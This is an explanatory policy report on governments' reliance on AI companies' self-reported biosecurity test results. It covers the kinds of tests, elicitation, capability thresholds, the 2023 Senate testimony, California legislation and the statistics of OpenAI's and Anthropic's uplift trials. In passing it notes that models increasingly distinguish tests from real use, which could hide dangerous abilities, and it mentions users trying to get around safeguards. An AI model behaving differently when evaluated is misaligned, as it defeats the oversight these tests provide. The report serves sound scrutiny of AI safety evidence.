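# Government reliance on AI companies' own biosecurity testing results

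## What do AI companies test for in biology, and who sees the results?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run such tests before a major release. They publish some of the results in a system card, a report released with a new model that includes its safety test results (some companies call it a "model card" or "model report"). Since 2023, lawmakers and government safety institutes have drawn heavily on these results because few people outside the companies had the models, staff or permission to run their own tests. How much a government can learn this way depends on what the tests measure and how much of the record the company shares.

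### The worry

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, raises two main concerns about biological and chemical threats. The first is that a model might help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, reproduce a known threat that they would otherwise have failed to make. More people could then attempt attacks, making attacks more likely and more frequent. The second is that an expert might use a model to develop something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI puts in the same class a model that could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment with no human involved, and it thinks a new threat of this kind could cause millions of deaths.

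Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes much the same division but describes the expert case more concretely. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and lacks only a specialist who could take a new weapon from design to use. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist in the world, and the danger is that the model could take the place of one.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a much weaker finding than showing that a model does give such help, and which of the two a company can honestly report depends largely on the kind of test it ran.

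### Four kinds of test

A biological capability evaluation tests how much a model could help with dangerous biological work. The cheapest kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which a computer scores the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names eight biological and chemical tests, at least two of them about troubleshooting. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models before release, has a benchmark of hard virology questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the OpenAI model's score on this benchmark as about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts.

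Every model gets the same benchmark questions, so benchmarks are good for tracking change from one release to the next. They are much less useful for judging what a person could do with the answers, because someone still has to carry out the work by hand in a laboratory. Newer tests partly address this by having the model perform tasks as well as answer questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model works through a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless stand-in organisms.

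In red teaming, experts question the model freely, looking for dangerous knowledge or behaviour. A virologist can follow up an odd answer, notice that a confident instruction would fail in practice, or try a line of questioning that no benchmark covers. But the results depend on the skill and patience of a few people, and another team cannot easily reproduce their judgement.

An uplift study, unlike the other two methods, involves novices. Researchers give one group of people the model and a second group only other resources, usually the internet, then set both groups the same task. The difference in their results is the uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, cites a definition under which such studies are often randomised controlled trials, as in medicine. This design comes closest to measuring what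 the model adds, which is the question in the companies' policies. But if the task is to write a plan, the study measures only whether the model helps people write better plans, and if the groups are small, one or two lucky participants can change the result.

In a laboratory study, participants carry out real procedures with safe materials. It can also be an uplift study if one group works without the model. This is about as close to actual misuse as a study can responsibly get, but it still differs because the materials are substitutes and participants attempt only some of the steps. Laboratory studies are also slow and expensive.

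Cost affects which tests companies run. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and decides in advance which scores would suggest danger. Expert red teaming and laboratory studies are among the separate "deep dives" that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group can request when it wants more evidence. If the automated scores are low enough, the group may not request any. So the evidence most relevant to the real danger exists mainly when someone inside the company has chosen to ask for it.

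### Why a low score can mislead

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. They may let it reason at length before it answers, give it software tools, or allow several attempts and keep the best. Weak elicitation understates capability, and an attacker with more time may get further than the testers did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, acknowledges that other people may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them. OpenAI treats any single round of results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

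In an October 2024 review, still posted on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but judged it unlikely that this had led it to seriously understate its models' abilities. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

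Safeguards also distort scores. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic between user and model. A model that refuses a question can score the same as one that doesn't know the answer, but an attacker who gets around the safeguards can use whatever ability the model has. Testers therefore want a version without safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had access to one version with the biological classifiers switched off, an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, and others with the full safeguards that the public would get.

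Scores from a model tested without its safeguards measure what it can do, while scores from the full version show what an ordinary user could get out of it. A score could mean either unless the version tested is identified. When a company keeps its model's inner workings private, only that company can provide a version without safeguards, which is the plainest reason outsiders depend on it.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

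Developers use test scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Each developer defines its own thresholds in its safety framework, and the wording differs between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level | Point of comparison | Who judges |
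|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: a novice can make a known threat | Critical: an expert can make a new threat, or the model can do the whole job alone | For High, the tools of 2021 | Internal group recommends, company leadership decides |
| Anthropic | Non-novel weapons: people with, say, an undergraduate science degree get significant help | Novel weapons: the model replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | Chief executive and "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
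| Google | Tracked capability level: material risk of attacks with significant harm | Critical capability level: help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI | Internal governance body |

How much a model adds depends on which of the three points of comparison is used. The same model can add a great deal to what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021, but much less to what that novice could have done with a good AI model from 2023. An uplift study run today, with a comparison group that uses today's internet, doesn't exactly match any of the three.

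Anthropic's older label, "AI Safety Level" (ASL), has changed meaning. In 2023 it applied to both models and safeguards, and from October 2024 only to safeguards. Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that passed the relevant threshold needed a package of protections called ASL-3 before release. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the label now describes only the protections in force on existing models. For future models, the company prefers to ask what argument a developer should make about the risk, rather than set a fixed list of controls.

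Companies also change their thresholds. Google added its lower level in April 2026, Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI would revise its framework next. A finding that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs a date and a version number before anyone can compare it with another.

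Each company judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold it wrote, and it does not decide on test scores alone. OpenAI describes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, while Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) states that the company decided to treat the product as High in biology. Both GPT-6.2 models have the same biological rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* in September 2026. A High rating obliges OpenAI to have strong safeguards ready before release, and a Critical rating obliges it to have them while the model is still in development.

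### One result on its way out

In an imaginary case, a developer gives a new model 200 written questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. The model scores 35 per cent on the first run. An engineer sees that the set-up cut the model's reasoning short and fixes it, and the score rises to 55 per cent. With safeguards on, the model refuses most of the questions and scores 10 per cent. Human experts average 40 per cent. Two of the biologists who graded the answers disagree about a dozen of them. Staff argue over whether the results show that the model could give a novice real help, and someone drafts a system card acknowledging that it might.

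The company holds all the evidence, including the model, the raw transcripts, any failed runs, and the drafts. Access can be limited even inside the company. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and promises to show the complete text to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, the rule was to show it to all staff with regular clearance.

A government safety institute may test the model next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

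An institute of this kind may get temporary access to the model and write a private report. SecureBio is not a government body, but its testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI gave it access on 26 October 2026. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Access before release can lead to changes in the product. After the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a version with firmer refusals.

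In the imaginary case, the institute puts its own questions to the model and might get a score near 55. It does not see the failed run, the graders' disagreement or the first draft unless the developer volunteers them. It can test only the versions the developer chose to supply during those weeks. If a doubt comes up after access ends, the institute may be able to retest only the public version, with its safeguards in place.

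The companies' frameworks promise governments little at this step. Google "aims" to inform the authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, so a worrying result short of that would not qualify. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators if it thinks a launch warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important material. Crossing a biological threshold does not by itself trigger that duty, although the company's oversight trust can ask for a review at any time. California and the European Union now also impose legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit them.

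Finally, a legislator gets the system card. Turner finds the biology on pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has separate sections for the tests of High and of Critical capability. The sixteen pages give a fair amount of detail, but they summarize weeks of work and many transcripts. Some of an institute's findings also reach the legislator through system cards, which the companies publish themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes a few pages on UK AISI's tests of the model's alignment and of how well people can monitor it.

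By now the imaginary result may have been reduced to one bar on a chart, showing 55 per cent beside the experts' 40, and a sentence in which the company announces its rating. The legislator cannot tell that a small change of set-up added 20 points, so has no reason to ask whether another change would add 10 more. The staff's argument about novices is also missing, so the legislator cannot tell that the rating was a close decision.

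McCaslin and colleagues find that companies' reports often leave out basic details of method, and they point to the commercial schedules on which the reports are written. Their checklist would have a developer state which safeguards were active, how many runs it made, what result would have ruled the danger in or out, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation of the results. Some omissions are justified because the details would help an attacker. Companies also withhold material to protect trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the dangerous details to an independent body, such as a safety institute, and print that body's statement in the model card. Legislators would still not see the transcripts, but they would know that someone outside the company had examined what it left out.

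## How did company test results become evidence for lawmakers?

Company results reach lawmakers through hearings as well as system cards. On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described some in person to a US Senate subcommittee. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

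*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could help someone misuse biology. It explains that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on specialist knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and the study tested whether AI could supply it. Amodei reported that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued as it had, he warned, there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers put guardrails in place. Many more people would then have the technical means to carry out a large-scale attack.

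Anthropic published a few more details the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the model through a secure interface without the public version's monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they tried but more common in others, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, although the effect was "likely small today". It had also found that changing the model's training and filtering its answers reduced the danger, and it had put both measures into use.

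This evidence is weakest on how the model compares with the internet. Anthropic listed measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so it had the judgement of experts who had used the model at length but no uplift study. It also did not publish scores, name the areas or say how many experts took part, because it considered the details "highly sensitive". Amodei told the senators that he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered interested senators a private briefing. He added that government officials had already been briefed and that all of them found the results "disquieting".

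The forecast also became less cautious during the afternoon. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, begins with the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony. He told the witnesses that several of them had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that "it may be shorter". When Amodei summarised his findings aloud, he left out the condition about guardrails. Later he described the biological risks as "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", whereas in his written testimony he had described a substantial risk. None of this was deceptive, and he had told the senators that Anthropic already had protections on its own models. But people who heard only the spoken version got a firmer prediction than the one he had written.

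Amodei thought it natural for government and outside groups to take the lead in this kind of testing, and he asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. He warned that without a way to measure the risk, any regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

### How the forecast turned out

The forecast of two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026, so it can now be checked. It holds up well on knowledge. Bengio and colleagues found that by February 2026, AI systems matched or beat experts on many benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The systems could also supply some of the practical know-how that people usually learn only by working in a laboratory, which is close to what Amodei had said was missing from Google and textbooks.

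It is much less clear whether more people could now carry out an attack. Anthropic returned to the question with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a small experiment, novices with the model did somewhat better than people without it, but even the best plan written with its help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues still saw "substantial uncertainty" in 2026. Some experts point out that an attacker must also obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

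An absence of attacks would not refute the forecast either, because Amodei was describing what might happen without guardrails, and the companies have added them. Anthropic was right about the direction of progress and about roughly when developers would have to take the danger seriously. Its stronger claim about who could carry out an attack remains unproven, and much of the evidence for judging that claim has come from Anthropic itself.

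### From Bletchley to California's first bill

Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had promised the White House they would test their systems for serious risks, including biosecurity risks. Blumenthal welcomed the promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration identified particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse. World leaders there also asked for a shared base of evidence, which led to the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on the report, UK AISI helps run its secretariat, and its writers have full discretion over its content. Industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers review existing research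 and do not test models themselves, so they rely on tests run by others.

In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against "critical harms" and set up a state body to oversee them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. When the bill reached the Assembly in June 2024, the analysis for members, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies rather than a test result. The employees wrote that they believed in the technology but saw serious risks in it, and that the companies themselves had acknowledged those risks.

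The companies disagreed about the bill. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it addressed "real and serious concerns with catastrophic risk" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill even after Wiener softened it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in the US Congress also opposed it, according to Roll Call (2024).

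Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), led that group. She had written to Wiener about the bill on 7 August. Roll Call reported that her group argued the bill's technical solutions assumed standards that were still in development. This objection was serious because, without an agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, a law that depends on the measurement gives a great deal of discretion to whoever does the measuring, which in 2024 was mostly the companies.

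Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether rules should depend on the cost and computing power needed to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks", and he faulted the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He also stressed, as the law firm Linklaters noted, that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. This emphasis increased the demand for evidence about particular models, which the companies were best placed to supply. He announced the same day that leading experts would help the state analyse AI's capabilities and risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

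### The California Report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group. It circulated a draft in March 2025 and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for new laws without arguing for any particular bill.

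For its general account of the risks, the working group relied on the first International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts. They had placed AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks for which evidence was growing but still unclear. For what had changed since the veto, the group turned to the companies. The evidence that AI could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had grown even since the March draft, Bommasani and colleagues wrote, and the companies' "own reporting" revealed worrying jumps in capability. They went on to cite five company documents:

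- In February 2025 OpenAI had rated the risk from one of its models as Medium for these weapons.
- Anthropic, in the same month, saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards.
- In April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
- In May Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them.
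- Google thought that a revised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach one of its critical capability levels within a few months. The level in question was for cyberattacks, not biology.

Very little of this is a test result. Three of the five items are predictions about future models, much like Amodei's in 2023, and the other two are a rating and a decision to take precautions. Bommasani and colleagues add one finding from Anthropic's system card, that Claude Opus 4 could help users to reach biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The only score in the passage, that OpenAI's o3 model outperforms 94 per cent of expert virologists, comes from a sixth source, which is not a company document. The passage leaves out what the test measured. Bengio and colleagues make clear that the experts and the model were competing at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which is a much narrower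 skill than virology.

The working group knew that the evidence was weak. It described methods for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc" and advised policymakers to ask what a model adds to the risks of older technologies such as search engines. It recounted how tobacco and oil companies had misrepresented important data while governments were deciding what to do, though it did not suggest that AI companies had the same motives. Its motto was "trust but verify", and it recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and fuller disclosure. Because these were proposals for the future, the group had to use existing reports to argue in June 2025 that the danger was growing.

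Wiener's office soon quoted the passage in a press release on the California State Senate website, using the sentence about the companies' "own reporting" and adding the names of OpenAI and Anthropic in brackets. By then he had a new bill, SB 53, on transparency by large developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), traces the bill's background through the veto and the working group. Anyone who read only the press release saw the test results after company staff had interpreted them for a system card, the working group had chosen a few lines from the card, and Wiener's office had chosen a few lines from the working group's text.

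Cuéllar later joined Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had become a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that oversees its public mission. In August, Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that he would be the company's first chief global affairs officer. Both appointments came after the California Report and are not evidence of bias in it, but they matter to anyone judging how separate Anthropic is from the people who advise governments about it.

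### How much of the evidence came from companies?

Reference lists offer a rough way to check whether company results were a main source of evidence. Bengio and colleagues make this easier by putting an asterisk beside every industry-affiliated reference. They count a paper as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company.

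The 2026 section on biological and chemical risks cites 81 sources, of which 18, or 22 per cent, have an asterisk marking them as company sources. On average, it cites these more often than the others. They account for 39 of the 116 citations in the text, boxes and captions, or 34 per cent. The section cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 eight times, more than any other document.

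The share of citations with an asterisk rises again, to half (13 of 26), in the two passages on whether general-purpose models give an attacker useful information and real help. The chart that compares models with experts over time relies entirely on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the section covers other topics, such as specialised tools for designing proteins, the screening of DNA orders and better defences against disease, and most of the references there are academic.

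The asterisk is an imperfect guide to independence. Some starred items are company policies or papers about scientific tools, not tests for danger. But the virology study has no asterisk, although it tested an OpenAI model. The source for an uplift study also has no asterisk, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, helped fund the study.

The California Report is closer to legislation, and the same count gives a more lopsided result. Five of the six sources cited in its passage on new threats are company documents, or four of five without Google's, which concerns cyberattacks. The sample is tiny, and the report has more than 130 references on subjects as far apart as tobacco and the design of the internet, but Wiener's office quoted this passage. Company documents were a minority of the overall evidence on AI and biology, but they were nearly all that California's working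 group cited on how dangerous the newest models had become.

From 2023 to mid-2025, lawmakers could find independent opinion fairly easily, but independent tests of the latest models were much scarcer. Two prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified beside Amodei in 2023. Russell wanted companies to recall any system that broke safety rules, for example by helping terrorists to build biological weapons. Bengio wanted non-profit organisations to bring together experts in AI, national security and biological weapons. Neither reported a biological experiment in his opening statement, so on that subject the senators had Anthropic's findings and the other witnesses' general concern. Amodei pointed to Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who had raised similar worries in the Senate that March. By mid-2025, lawmakers could also consult the first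 International AI Safety Report and studies from RAND and the US National Academies.

### Why legislators turned to the companies

Company test results became evidence for lawmakers mainly because the companies controlled access to their models. Only Anthropic could have supplied the version that its experts tested in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) pointed out that, more than a year later, companies had voluntarily agreed to test their models before release but no law required it. Legislators could see what the companies chose to test and publish.

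Cost mattered too, though perhaps less than it seemed at the time. Russell told the senators that no government agency could match the money going into AI. He had seen figures suggesting that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into start-ups working on human-level AI, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science. But he was talking about the cost of building these systems, not of testing them. The 150 hours of expert time behind Amodei's testimony come to about four working weeks for one person. Even with the staff who built the tests included, a government that had access to the model and people who knew how to question it could have afforded a study like that in 2023. Large laboratory studies would have been harder to afford.

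Secrecy also limited the public evidence. Governments study biological threats, but much of the relevant data is classified, especially data on other states' use of AI. Researchers outside government might break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons if they ran a realistic study of weapons development or published the results. A company can partly avoid these problems by publishing its conclusion and withholding the details, as Anthropic did in 2023. Legislators can then quote that conclusion in public, unlike a classified briefing.

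A company's warnings also tend to carry more weight when they go against its own interest, because people expect a business to play down the dangers of what it sells. Blumenthal thanked the witnesses for their "objective, fact-based views". Amodei went further than he needed to, writing that strict testing might substantially slow AI development and that this might be necessary.

Amodei's interests were mixed. A warning that a model may soon replace scarce experts also advertises how capable the model is. He argued that working at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong position to "see ahead and warn about risks", which is a reason for the company to exist. He also wanted every new model to pass safety tests, a rule that would be easier on a company that already ran them. The senators recognised some of this. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, questioned Amodei about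 Google's stake in Anthropic, which press reports put at $300 million and at least 10 per cent, and said he was worried about a handful of companies controlling the technology. Blumenthal said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate" and that AI was too important for that to happen again.

The 2025 system cards are a better example of evidence against interest than the 2023 testimony. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had no obvious wish to supply arguments for another bill, yet it wrote that its models were close to a High rating in biology, which would require extra safeguards. Because this admission went against OpenAI's interests, it deserves some weight, even if outsiders cannot check all the tests behind it. The same reasoning does not apply to reassuring results, because a company gives up nothing by announcing that its model is safe.

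## What did the companies' own studies find?

In January 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave people at most a little help with researching a biological attack. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out serious help from its newest model, and by late 2026 both companies treated their best models as able to help novices with known weapons. Their conclusions changed partly because the models improved greatly and partly because the companies changed what they were trying to prove.

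### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an uplift study with 100 participants. Fifty had PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, each about a different organism so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. The graders did not know who had used the model.

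On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than the experts without it, and the students with it averaged 0.25 points more than those without. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students, though OpenAI suspected that part of this gain came from the longer answers people wrote with the model. GPT-4 did not save time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more original methods.

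None of these differences was statistically significant, meaning that none was large enough for OpenAI to dismiss chance as the cause, but that result depends on how OpenAI corrected for making many comparisons. It compared people on five measures and five tasks, among both experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons if it counted every combination. The usual standard allows one false positive in 20, so two or three of the 50 would look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, that tightens the standard from one in 20 to one in 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, but did not specify whether this meant the experts, the students or both.

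The correction is justified because anyone free to pick from 50 results afterwards can nearly always find an impressive one. But accuracy was the obvious main outcome, and naming it in advance would have cut the number of tests to two. OpenAI also conceded that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false positives, whereas with a dangerous model a false negative could do much more harm. It had built the study as a "tripwire", which is not much use if it responds only to very large effects.

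This study could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect. With 25 people in each group and no correction for multiple comparisons, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between individuals). With a correction for 50 comparisons, the gain would have to be more than 1.1 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, which would be a very large effect for a few hours with a chatbot.

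Several features of the study probably made GPT-4 look less helpful than it was. The model had no web browsing or data analysis tools, and some people in the GPT-4 groups never used it. The students had the public version, which refused some requests, and they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts had a research version that answered directly, so their larger gain could reflect their expertise or the better version of the model.

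However, the participants only wrote answers. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, and thought a lack of laboratory access or skill was more likely to hold an attacker back.

A government reading this study in early 2024 could reasonably conclude that an afternoon with GPT-4 did not greatly improve anyone's ability to research an attack. But the study was probably too small to detect a moderate gain, so it could not rule out that GPT-4 gave some help, and it provided very little evidence about the next model.

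### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic did not think quiz scores were enough, so it ran several controlled trials to compare the help people got from its models with what they could get from the internet, the easiest alternative for an attacker. In the trial described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

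This test was more realistic than OpenAI's, with more time, better tools and no model safeguards, but its groups were less than half the size. It was unusual for a company to run such a trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently leaves out older work such as the GPT-4 study.

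In Anthropic's study, participants with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, compared with 42 per cent for those with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for those with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of each group's score to the control group's, which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, was 1.53 under the same updated rubric. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

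Anthropic's own analysis of the threat had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. But the control group averaged 25 per cent, so a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125 per cent, as Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. If the rubric stops at 100, the ratio could not have exceeded 4. Anthropic offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but if that means 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the control group's average left room for a gain of only 75 points. In practice, only the 2.8 threshold was useful, and Opus 4 came in just under it.

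### How two small groups produce a ratio of 2.5

Anthropic did not publish individual scores, but invented ones can show how the ratio is calculated. Suppose nine people using only the internet scored 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 28, 33, 39 and 46 per cent, an average of 25, and nine others with Opus 4 scored 46, 50, 53, 58, 62, 66, 71, 77 and 84, an average of 63. Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, which matches Anthropic's figure apart from rounding.

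If the best person in the internet group had scored 8 instead of 46 over the two days, that group's average would have dropped to about 21 and the ratio would have risen to 3.0, well past 2.8, with no change in the model. If the weakest person had scored 46 instead of 8, the ratio would have been about 2.2. The ratio is this sensitive because it is calculated by dividing by the internet group's average, which is small. An average of 22.5 per cent instead of 25 would have put Opus 4 at exactly 2.8.

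Anthropic gave each of these two averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 points, but it did not define the margin. If it is the standard deviation, as it roughly is for the invented scores, the plausible range of the ratio follows in four steps:

1. Divide 13 by the square root of nine, the number of people in a group. Each average is then uncertain by about 4.3 points, a quantity called the standard error.
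2. Express that as a share of each average. It is 17 per cent of 25, but only 7 per cent of 63.
3. Square the two shares, add them and take the square root, which gives a combined uncertainty of about 19 per cent.
4. For a 95 per cent range, go about two of these units in each direction on a logarithmic scale. This amounts to dividing and multiplying the ratio by 1.44, so the range is about 1.8 to 3.6.

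The margin could also mean something else, and the answer changes a good deal.

| What "± 13" might mean | Approximate 95 per cent range for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation: the spread between individuals | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95 per cent margin on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of each average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

These ranges are rough, and fully accounting for such small groups would widen them. All three include 2.8. On the first two readings, Opus 4 almost certainly helped people write better plans, but the trial could not show whether it helped more or less than the level Anthropic considered acceptable. On the third reading, the trial could not firmly establish that Opus 4 helped at all.

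### "Unable to rule out"

Anthropic considered 2.53 close enough to 2.8 that it was "unable to rule out" the need for ASL-3 protections. The trial was only one of several tests of whether those protections were needed, and the others gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50 per cent is reassuring, above 80 is alarming | 83 and 72 per cent |
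| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1 per cent | Above it, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet already was |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Getting designs past DNA-order screening | Complete success on at least one | No complete success |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Human level on three |
| Red teaming by Deloitte | No fixed bar | More risk at some stages, but critical errors |

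The table does not show that Opus 4 could guide a novice through an attack. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models, though Anthropic thought the human grading made that test unreliable. The virology task scores are also generous, because Anthropic counted the best of five attempts on one task and any success in five attempts on the other, and an attacker might not know which attempt was the good one.

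Anthropic divides its tests into two types, and the distinction explains most of its decision. A rule-out test can show that a model is too weak to be a concern, because a model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the real task. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model is dangerous. It is far harder to build and usually requires an uplift study. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. When a model passes one, the company has less reason to think the model is safe, but no proof that it is dangerous.

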